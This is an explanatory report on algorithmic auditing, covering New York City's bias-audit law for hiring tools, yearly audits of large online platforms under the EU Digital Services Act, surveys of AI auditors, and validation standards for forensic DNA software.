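Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The men's ratio is 1.00 by definition. If the tool had selected three more women, their ratio would have been 0.80. Even if the tool favoured neither sex, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The rules do not require the auditor to report a margin of error, so an applicant who reads "0.75" cannot easily tell how precise the figure is.

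In a small group, a single selection can change the ratio substantially. The department illustrates its rules with invented figures for 2,571 applicants, and only one ratio in that example, the one for Native American or Alaska Native women, falls below 0.80. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules therefore let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must still publish the group's size and rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

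The scoring rate can also hide disparities among the highest scorers, because it counts only whether candidates score above the median. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, both scoring rates are 50% and the published impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists reliance on measures that do not match how employers use the tools among the main defects of these audits.

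### No pass mark

Local Law 144 does not specify what ratio is acceptable. In the department's second hypothetical example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the rate for Asian women is only a third of the top group's. An employer with that result would comply with the law by publishing it and could keep using the tool.

Other laws against discrimination still apply. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has long used the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a practice puts the group at a disadvantage, whatever the employer intended. The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb, and neither a ratio of 0.75 nor one of 0.85 settles whether an employer has discriminated unlawfully.

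The city uses the formula in the federal guideline, so an employer must calculate the number that a federal investigator or an applicant's lawyer would want and post it on its website. Publishing the number does not protect the employer from a lawsuit.

The federal part of this threat may have weakened. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against adverse impact. Burrows still regards the Civil Rights Act as one of the few tools against biased hiring software.

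### What pooling can hide

Two employers use the same tool and give their records to the same auditor. The figures are again invented.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 160 of 400 (40%) | 168 of 400 (42%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 200 of 500 (40%) | 188 of 500 (37.6%) | 0.94 |

Employer A selects women at half the rate of men, but because it contributed its data, it may post the pooled figure of 0.94. The auditor had Employer A's records and could have calculated its individual figure of 0.50, but the rules don't require this.

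Pooling employers' data can also create a disparity that no individual employer has. Suppose one employer selects 60% of both its 300 male and its 100 female applicants, and another selects 20% of both its 100 male and its 300 female applicants. Together they select 200 of 400 men and 120 of 400 women, which gives a ratio of 0.60.

An employer with 30 applicants a year cannot produce a meaningful ratio on its own, which is a good reason to permit pooling. But large employers with years of data may also pool, and the department's first worked example is a pooled audit that a vendor arranged.

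### What employers posted

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the audits as job seekers would. Wright and colleagues gave them 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of 511. Most of the employers on the list had hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The students spent up to half an hour searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found two more audits this way.

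| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Employers that hire Cornell graduates offer mostly professional jobs, so the result may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants. But the list of 511 employers included some whose audits the team had already found in a pilot study, so the 5% figure for audits is probably too high for employers of this kind.

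The audits were also hard to find. The pilot study had found 14 employers' audits within a month of the law taking effect, but *NYC AI Audit Law*, a mid-September 2023 report by Fleischer-Black, found results from only five companies. The student investigators clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for well over a year and, by early November 2024, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law does not cover all such software. The city keeps no public archive, and some employers and auditors replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The older figures needed to check whether a tool has improved may therefore be gone.

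The published results looked good. The 18 employers in the Cornell study had posted 13 different reports, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.80. Under the 2% rule, employers had withheld a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Missing data on applicants' sex and race adds to the uncertainty. In the city's first invented example, the ratio for Black men was 0.806, but the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If just two of them were Black men whom the tool had rejected, and the other 248 did not affect the ratio, it would drop below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues analyzed the real audits this way and found that in many cases the tool might violate the four-fifths rule once they accounted for the missing data.

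### Enforcement

The department relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

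The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies' posted audits that the department had reviewed. They found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on whether they were violations. The two bodies reached these different results under the same rules, even though the law's central calculation is simple. The department had not used its workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

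Researchers already knew that all 32 companies had posted an audit, so the comparison can't be used to judge employers that posted none. It is also unclear how far the department may pursue those employers. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law permits proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it.

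The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and 1 in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review posted audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for a complaint.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the department now has more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to the law firm's clients, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's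 *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. In October 2026 the council held a hearing on ten AI bills. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several of the bills would require businesses to comply with standards nobody had yet written.

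### Why so few audits appeared

An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit somewhere obscure or withheld an unfavourable one. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

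Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not cover them, which suggests that many employers believe this. But an employer that knew it was breaking the law would have had little reason to answer. That answer could also mean either that a firm has no such tool or that it has one and claims to give the score little weight. One company said it used covered tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

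The risk of a lawsuit gives employers a motive not to publish their audit results. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. If the chance of paying that were one in fifty, the expected cost would be about $11,000. A discrimination lawsuit that relied on a published ratio of 0.75 could cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

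Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that New York City's law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. In its account of the same research, the Ada Lovelace Institute could identify only about 20 employers that had completed and published an audit. Several audit firms said clients with tools covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule.

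If that is right, nine low ratios out of 386 would be very surprising unless employers were withholding bad results. But few people were interviewed, and those who sell audits stand to gain from a stricter law. The ratios could also look good because vendors know about the four-fifths rule and may design their tools to meet it, or because pooled data or a median cut-off can hide a disparity from everyone, including the employer. The researchers found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups. It never replied to their questions, and it may just have stopped using the tool.

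Weak enforcement is compatible with all of these explanations, since employers risk little by withholding an audit and nobody corrects those who interpret the law's exemptions broadly. The Comptroller established that enforcement was poor, but not that better enforcement would have produced more audits.

A more active department could find out by asking a sample of employers that have published no audit which tools they use, how much weight the output carries and whether they have ever commissioned an audit. If most had no covered tool, employers would be largely obeying a narrow law. If many had unpublished audits, fines would be a suitable remedy. If most had tools that just missed the definition, fines would do nothing, and the council would have to change the definition. Wright and colleagues suggest changing it to cover any system that turns data about job seekers into a score or ranking,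 however the employer says it uses the result.

### The case for a narrow audit

The calculation has an advantage over most earlier audit frameworks because two auditors with the same records will get the same ratio, whereas they might assign different grades on the Norwegian auditors' scale of low, medium and high. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) could therefore write a program to do the work for their audit firm, Eticas.ai, as they report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits into a single dataset because every audit was supposed to report the same quantities, although finding the audits and extracting the figures took them hundreds of hours. Employers must also publish the number of applicants and the rates, so any reader can check the arithmetic.

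Wright and colleagues also see a benefit inside companies, because complying requires an employer to record how its tool affects different groups and think about whether it needs the tool. A law with vaguer and more ambitious criteria might have produced longer reports and less measurement.

The name "bias audit" is part of the problem, because the auditor performs a fixed calculation and reports the figures without drawing a conclusion. Accountants would probably call this agreed-upon procedures. When the law took effect, however, some news reports said that companies would have to prove their software free of racial and gender bias. The calculation leaves out age and disability, and does not consider who was qualified. It also leaves out the human recruiters who would otherwise make the decision, so a candidate cannot tell from a ratio of 0.75 whether a person would have been fairer.

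A pass mark would give the ratio more force, but it would also increase the incentive to choose whichever period or pool of employers produces 0.81. The choice of data is this audit's weakest point, and the city could tighten it while keeping the simple formula. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive, a standard format and the preservation of old audits. The city could also require every employer with enough data to publish its own ratios beside the pooled ones, so Employer A would have to show its applicants the 0.50. This would add little work because the auditor already has the records.

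## Yearly audits of large online platforms under EU law, 2022 to 2026

Unlike a New York bias auditor, the auditor of a large online platform in the European Union has to reach a conclusion about whether the platform obeys dozens of legal duties. One of these is to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society.

These duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in October 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, Amazon's store and Wikipedia. Under Article 37, each of them must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks, among other things, how the service handles advertising, recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees) and reports of illegal content, and whether it follows any codes of conduct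 it has joined. The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, are to assess the "systemic risks" of the service, for example to children, public debate or fundamental rights, and to reduce them.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for conducting these audits. It is the most detailed legal standard so far for auditing algorithmic systems.

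### Hiring the auditor and opening the doors

The platform chooses its own auditor and must check that the firm is independent. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) sets out the main conditions. The firm must not have sold the platform non-audit services in the previous twelve months, and it may not audit the platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. Non-audit services include advice on complying with the DSA and one-off tests of the platform's content moderation. They do not include financial audits, so a platform may hire the firm that already audits its accounts.

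Unlike New York, the EU also requires auditors to have expertise in risk management and in the technology. Several firms may pool their expertise as long as each is independent. But the regulation does not create a licence for these auditors or a body to inspect and discipline them.

Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of its algorithms and how they interact. The auditor can then demand any data the audit requires, including personal data, and access to computer systems, test environments, staff, premises and subcontractors. ProPublica and the Gender Shades researchers received no such documents and had no right to demand data or access.

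### Audit risk and the tests that follow from it

For each duty, the auditor first estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. This risk has three parts: inherent risk (that the service breaks the rule, given what it is and who uses it), control risk (that the platform's own checks miss the problem) and detection risk (that the auditor misses it).

The European Commission gives no formula, but accountants commonly multiply the three risks. An auditor might put the chance of a breach at 50% and expect the platform's controls to miss 40% of breaches. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing the platform at 5%, the auditor's own work may then miss no more than a quarter of the breaches the controls missed, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the auditor expected the controls to miss only 10%, the first two risks would multiply to 5%, and the formula would require no further testing. An auditor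 who overestimates the controls will therefore test too little.

The regulation sets some minimum requirements to guard against this. The auditor must test the internal controls for every duty. To assess compliance itself, the auditor must at least carry out a "substantive analytical procedure", which means studying information and inferring from it whether the platform complied. Experiments or measurements on an algorithm are compulsory only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. Doubts may arise from the auditor's own scepticism, from Commission guidance or from events during the audit. The preamble is more demanding than the binding articles. It says methods for algorithmic systems should include tests, and suggests simulated environments, scraping and attempts to trick the system.

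The auditor also draws any samples without interference from the platform and justifies their size. If the service is personalised, the samples should cover the groups of users that the algorithm treats differently.

### Conclusions and the platform's reply

The auditor has to reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the accountants' two grades, and give one of three conclusions on each duty.

- **Positive** means the platform complied.
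- **Positive with comments** also means that it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the platform's benchmarks.
- **Negative** means it did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance has to explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that failed thirty.

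The auditor attaches recommendations to every conclusion that is not plainly positive. The platform must respond to them within a month in an audit implementation report, but it may decline to follow them if it gives reasons. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the platform must publish the audit report within three months of the audit, and regulators may take the results into account.

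### Two rounds of results

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, conducted 17 of them. X (formerly Twitter) chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a specialist firm. In a second round in late 2025, 23 services published audits. Two others, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no report by December 2025.

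KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) combines the results. KPMG has a stake in the subject because it audits some of these platforms.

| Conclusions on individual duties | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, 19 of the 23 services nevertheless received a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, got a fully positive one.

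The shares in the table add up to 100% in both years, although auditors declined to conclude on many duties. KPMG must therefore have left those cases out, which makes a platform look better if its auditor reached no conclusion on the difficult questions. Four services were also new in 2025, and X had changed its auditor. The improvement may be real, but these figures are not enough to establish it. Wikipedia, which Holistic AI audited in both years, went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of them of any service in 2025, so either Wikipedia got worse or its auditor got stricter.

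The results also depend heavily on the type of duty. These are KPMG's figures for three duties in 2025.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people who report content what was decided and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors can count late or missing notifications, but nobody has defined a failed risk assessment. This probably explains why platforms got much better audit results for managing risks to society than for sending notifications.

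The audits found real problems where the duties were concrete. In the first round, according to Zornetta, auditors identified material inaccuracies in the transparency reports of nearly every platform. Platforms use these reports to publish figures on the content they remove. Outsiders had long suspected that the reports were unreliable but could not check them.

### Declining to conclude

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no conclusion on systemic risks because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. EY, which audited Facebook, gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the rules on protecting minors and on manipulative design.

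The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong, had recommended this approach in many such cases. It argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

Holznagel replies in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a duty under investigation. EY also could not cite a lack of access, since it reported that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully. Holznagel's argument is the stronger one. An auditor can never rule out that somebody else knows more. An open investigation is a reason for doubt, and under the delegated regulation doubt should lead to more testing. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the practice.

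The regulation allows a negative overall opinion only when a platform has at least one negative conclusion on an individual duty. Audit firms have not applied this rule consistently. KPMG reports that in 2025 X had no negative conclusions but got a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion for the same reason.

### One duty at YouTube and at X

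An auditor of the duty to assess systemic risks must examine how the platform identified its risks, including those specific to one country or language, and how it judged their probability and severity. The auditor must also examine what evidence the platform used and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. Finally, the auditor must consider whether the platform identified the risks "appropriately", which concerns the result as well as the procedure.

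Suppose a video site gives a low score to the risk that its recommendations will lead teenagers to videos glorifying extreme dieting. One auditor might check that the site followed its own scoring method and wrote down its reasons. Another might set up accounts for fictional 14-year-olds, watch a few fitness videos and record what the site recommends next.

EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), which covers 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, is much closer to the first approach. In the passages Holznagel quotes, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons YouTube gave for the probability and severity of each risk. It examined the documentation and code of the recommender systems and confirmed that their main parameters matched YouTube's public description. It concluded from the written reasoning in the risk assessment that YouTube had properly considered how people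 might manipulate the service. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned the scoring criteria or formed its own view of the risks, but the wording suggested to him that it had done neither.

Checking the code against the public description is useful, and few outsiders could do it, but code alone rarely reveals how a platform behaves.

EY found no breach of this duty, though its overall opinion on YouTube was negative because of breaches of other duties. EY also states in the opening pages of its report that it offers no opinion or assurance of any kind on how YouTube designs, runs or monitors its algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in reports on other platforms. This wording can be defended, because finding that YouTube assessed its risks does not mean finding that its algorithm is safe. But the risk assessment has to cover the design of the recommender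 system, and it is hard to see how an auditor can judge the assessment without a view on that design.

The law requires Google to publish EY's report, but EY offers assurance only to Google, the Commission and the national regulator. It says nobody else should use the report, including YouTube's users.

FTI was stricter with X, even though the Commission was investigating the platform over the same duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data risks but did not provide it. FTI also objected that X had listed its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" only as a safeguard. Under this policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people, and FTI expected X to consider that leaving the posts up might also create risks. X was the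 only platform in the first round with negative conclusions on systemic risk.

These are still mostly faults in X's procedures, and FTI was not strict about everything. According to Zornetta, FTI accepted that X gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires, although the Commission had already accused X of failing to do so.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation, the uncertain meaning of the duties and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X was free to change auditors, and Albert notes that other EU audit rules require companies to do so periodically. But when a platform can drop a harsh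 auditor after a year, other auditors will see that harsh findings could lose them a client.

### Same rule, different audits

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The law requires platforms that offer several recommendation options to let users switch between them. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings and determined that the choice influenced them. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the option was there and easy to find. KPMG said it could not establish whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system.

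The law also bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate. For Meta's platforms, EY treated users' stated age as reasonable certainty, although children can lie about their age.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence tended to give worse conclusions, while unsupported claims tended to accompany positive conclusions. They saw only the public reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. If the annexes do not, the system penalises candour. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' rules for influencers who post paid content and found a similar pattern. Every platform passed, although the auditors interpreted the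 duty differently and examined it with varying rigour.

Solarova and colleagues propose a better test, which uses simulated users whose behaviour the auditor controls. This is essentially the sock puppet audit of 2014, except that a DSA auditor can ask the platform for a test environment.

### Who writes the criteria?

The main dispute is about the benchmarks. The DSA does not define how fast "timely" is or how much risk reduction is "reasonable". EY states in its report on YouTube that Google's management is responsible for interpreting the law and developing benchmarks where necessary. EY's contract with Meta also rules out opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook audit where EY gave its own reading of the DSA or called Meta's reading inadequate.

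Some of Meta's benchmarks are now public as a result. Facebook defines a "timely" answer to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. It considers that a user "frequently" posts illegal content from the seventh violation in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient. An auditor who applies this benchmark will pass a platform that does not penalize a user's first six violations in a year.

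The auditors have a respectable defence, because the accounting standard they work under does not let them audit against vague criteria, and "reasonable" is vague. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the broad and subjective wording of the duties and asks for more guidance. The delegated regulation also points auditors towards the platform's own benchmarks by directing them to base the audit criteria on information from the platform. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the preamble recommends "positive with comments".

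Critics object that this makes the audit a check of the platform's own account. Zornetta quotes a description of the benchmarks as an "answer key" that companies provide for marking their own homework. Holznagel argues that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, so they have to interpret the law, and the platform's benchmarks can at most supply the units of measurement. He accepts that auditors would then disagree, as lower courts do, but thinks this would help clarify the law.

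His reading of Article 37 is convincing, but the remedy has a drawback. DSA auditors have no appeals process to settle their disagreements, as courts do, so if one firm allows 72 hours and another 24, their conclusions are not comparable. However, the platforms' benchmarks fail another requirement of the accountants' own standard, that criteria be neutral, because they reflect each company's view of how leniently the law should treat it.

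Supporters of the system expect benchmarks to build up year by year. The delegated regulation encourages this by providing that auditors should consult earlier audits, reports on similar platforms and new Commission guidance. In the supporters' view, the first reports were valuable mainly as a baseline.

The best evidence for the optimists concerns the protection of children. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their procedures with these guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and judged Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

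So benchmarks can develop, but here the regulator's guidelines were decisive, not exchanges between auditors. Most systemic risks have no such guidelines. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), by ECNL, a European non-profit legal centre, identified five major gaps in the assessments that platforms published from 2023 to 2025 and expressed doubt that the assessments would bring meaningful accountability.

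### The third round and the Commission's review

The third round of reports was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. The Commission has been enforcing the law mostly without the auditors' help. KPMG counted 58 requests for information to platforms by early 2026, which had led to 15 investigations. DSA fines now total €870 million, according to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). AliExpress accounts for €550 million, Temu for €200 million and X for €120 million.

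The Commission bases such decisions on its own findings, and audits can add only background. AliExpress's first audit could add little on systemic risk because the auditor gave no conclusion. Regulators did use the first audits and risk assessments to compile a report on the most prominent and recurrent risks across platforms. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes that report.

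On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how the DSA has worked, for a review due by November 2027. The review will consider how companies comply and what part outside groups should play in enforcement. Holznagel has suggested revising the delegated regulation and supporting voluntary auditing standards, and both changes would fit the review.

According to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, the Commission has classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, with extra duties from the end of December 2026. Its first audit report is due about a year later under the delegated regulation. The audit will cover only the DSA, since the EU AI Act's conformity assessments and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are separate. Under the delegated regulation, auditors of chat services built on large language models are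 to examine the company's own controls first and choose their tests according to how robust those controls are.

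## What auditors say they lack, and how one audit standard fell short in use, 2022 to 2026

Auditors under the Digital Services Act can demand data, documents and interviews with staff, but they have to judge clients who can replace them against vague duties. Before the first of these audits came out, two groups of researchers asked people in the field what stopped them from auditing AI properly.

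### Asking the auditors

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people and 189 organisations that audited AI systems or did related work. They interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to contacts at every one of these organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, only 56 had taken part in an audit. The others were mostly researchers and campaigners, so some of the survey's figures describe what people around the field wanted rather than what auditors did.

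Only 7% of the auditors followed a standardised framework with its own set of tools. The rest mostly built their own methods, often for one type of system. The head of internal audit at a social media company told the researchers that there were "literally no standards". About three quarters of the auditors checked a system's accuracy and fairness on sample data, but about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision.

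For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from technology companies, universities, government, newsrooms and campaign groups. They recruited most of the practitioners through their own professional networks in North America and Europe. They also collected 390 tools for auditors, from software to checklists, and sorted them by the stage of an audit each supports.

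| Stage | Purpose of the tools | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding out which systems to audit and whom they may hurt | 43 |
| Standards | Setting and managing the criteria | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Giving auditors controlled access to a company's model or data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measuring and explaining what the system does | 116 |
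| Communication | Presenting the results | 2 |
| Advocacy | Pressing for change afterwards | 13 |

(The numbers add up to more than 390 because some tools serve several stages.)

The 184 tools for standards include 75 statements of principle, which are too general to serve as audit criteria. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that developers have neglected the beginning and end of an audit. The tool count alone is weak evidence for that, since an auditor can write a report in an ordinary word processor, and the interviewees mentioned tools for communication and advocacy less often than the others. The interviews give better evidence of a different gap, in tools for understanding data. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what a dataset's tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them. The researchers found no audit tool for that task.

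Both studies describe the field before New York's law and the Digital Services Act had produced much auditing, and Ojewale and colleagues stopped collecting tools in September 2023. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop paper, evidently continues the same research. It reports the same gaps from interviews with 35 practitioners and a collection of more than 400 tools, and adds that many evaluation tools work in only one language.

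### What later reviews still find

In September 2025, Verma and colleagues still listed poor tools, missing metrics, restricted access, unclear requirements for auditors' skills and weak rules on independence as problems in AI auditing. They reviewed existing literature instead of asking auditors and took several of these points from Ojewale and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

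They also describe a problem with developers, many of whom treat records of how they collected and labelled their data as optional, partly because they work on several projects at once and move on quickly. Even an auditor with full access may then find that the records were never made. Systems that keep learning after release are harder still to audit, because they have no fixed dataset to examine.

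The August 2026 review by Davis and colleagues is narrower and more detailed, covering audits that look beyond the model. An auditor doing such an audit in a hospital might check whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format, how doctors use its recommendations, or what happens when one AI system's summaries feed into another's risk scores.

Davis and colleagues searched six academic databases for papers that mentioned AI and auditing close together, and added 77 documents they already had, for a total of 4,259. Removing duplicates and retracted papers left 2,791. Three reviewers screened these, with two votes deciding whether a document went forward, and kept 58. Hardly anyone in AI uses the term "system integration audit", so the researchers could not rely on searching for it, and the selection depends on their judgement of what counts as one.

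The 58 documents contain more than 28 approaches, including protocols, scorecards, simulations and mobile apps, which are meant to assess 33 qualities. One audit lists 18. Technical performance is the most common quality, covered in 69% of the documents. Some researchers who set out to audit a system measured only its model. Few documents cover qualities specific to connected systems. Compatibility (whether the parts work together) appears in 10%, and oversight (whether somebody has clear authority over decisions) appears in 7%.

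More than half of the documents do not specify who the auditor is, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Nearly two-thirds are proposals, which may reflect academic incentives more than auditors' work, because academics have more reason to publish a new method than to report on the routine use of an old one. Davis and colleagues excluded documents not in English, and also ISO and IEEE standards, which they considered inaccessible or underdeveloped. The review therefore shows how little researchers had built on standards by November 2024, when the search ended, but not how many usable standards existed.

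### A standard for DNA software

Forensic laboratories offer a rare chance to compare a published audit standard with audits that meet it. Many of them use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. Suppose police find DNA from three people on a shoe. The software compares two hypotheses, one that the suspect and two unknown people left the DNA, and another that three unknown people did. Its result is a likelihood ratio:

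likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data under the first hypothesis ÷ probability of the same data under the second

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute. A laboratory analyst must first estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

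The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), usually called ASB 018, sets requirements for testing such software. (The board belongs to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences.) The developer must validate the software, and each laboratory must then conduct its own study before using it in criminal cases. In that second study, the laboratory must:

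- "address" accuracy (whether the ratio matches one calculated by other means), sensitivity (whether the software includes true contributors), specificity (whether it excludes everyone else) and precision (how much the ratio varies when the same test runs again)
- test samples of known composition that represent its casework in the number of contributors, the proportions of their DNA and the total amount, including samples in poor condition
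- evaluate the inputs that analysts choose, and "consider" what happens if they overestimate or underestimate the number of contributors
- judge which types of sample it needs, and how many of each, to show the software's potential limitations
- document the study and keep the records

The study is supposed to establish for which kinds of sample the laboratory can rely on the software. In two federal cases, in 2024 and 2025, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. In a 2023 case, the court counted compliance with ASB 018 in favour of admitting the evidence.

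### How five audits complied

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treat the laboratory's study as an audit and ask how little a laboratory can do and still meet the standard. They searched a public repository and found five reports that laboratories had completed between 2016 and 2024, all on STRmix. Two came from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland.

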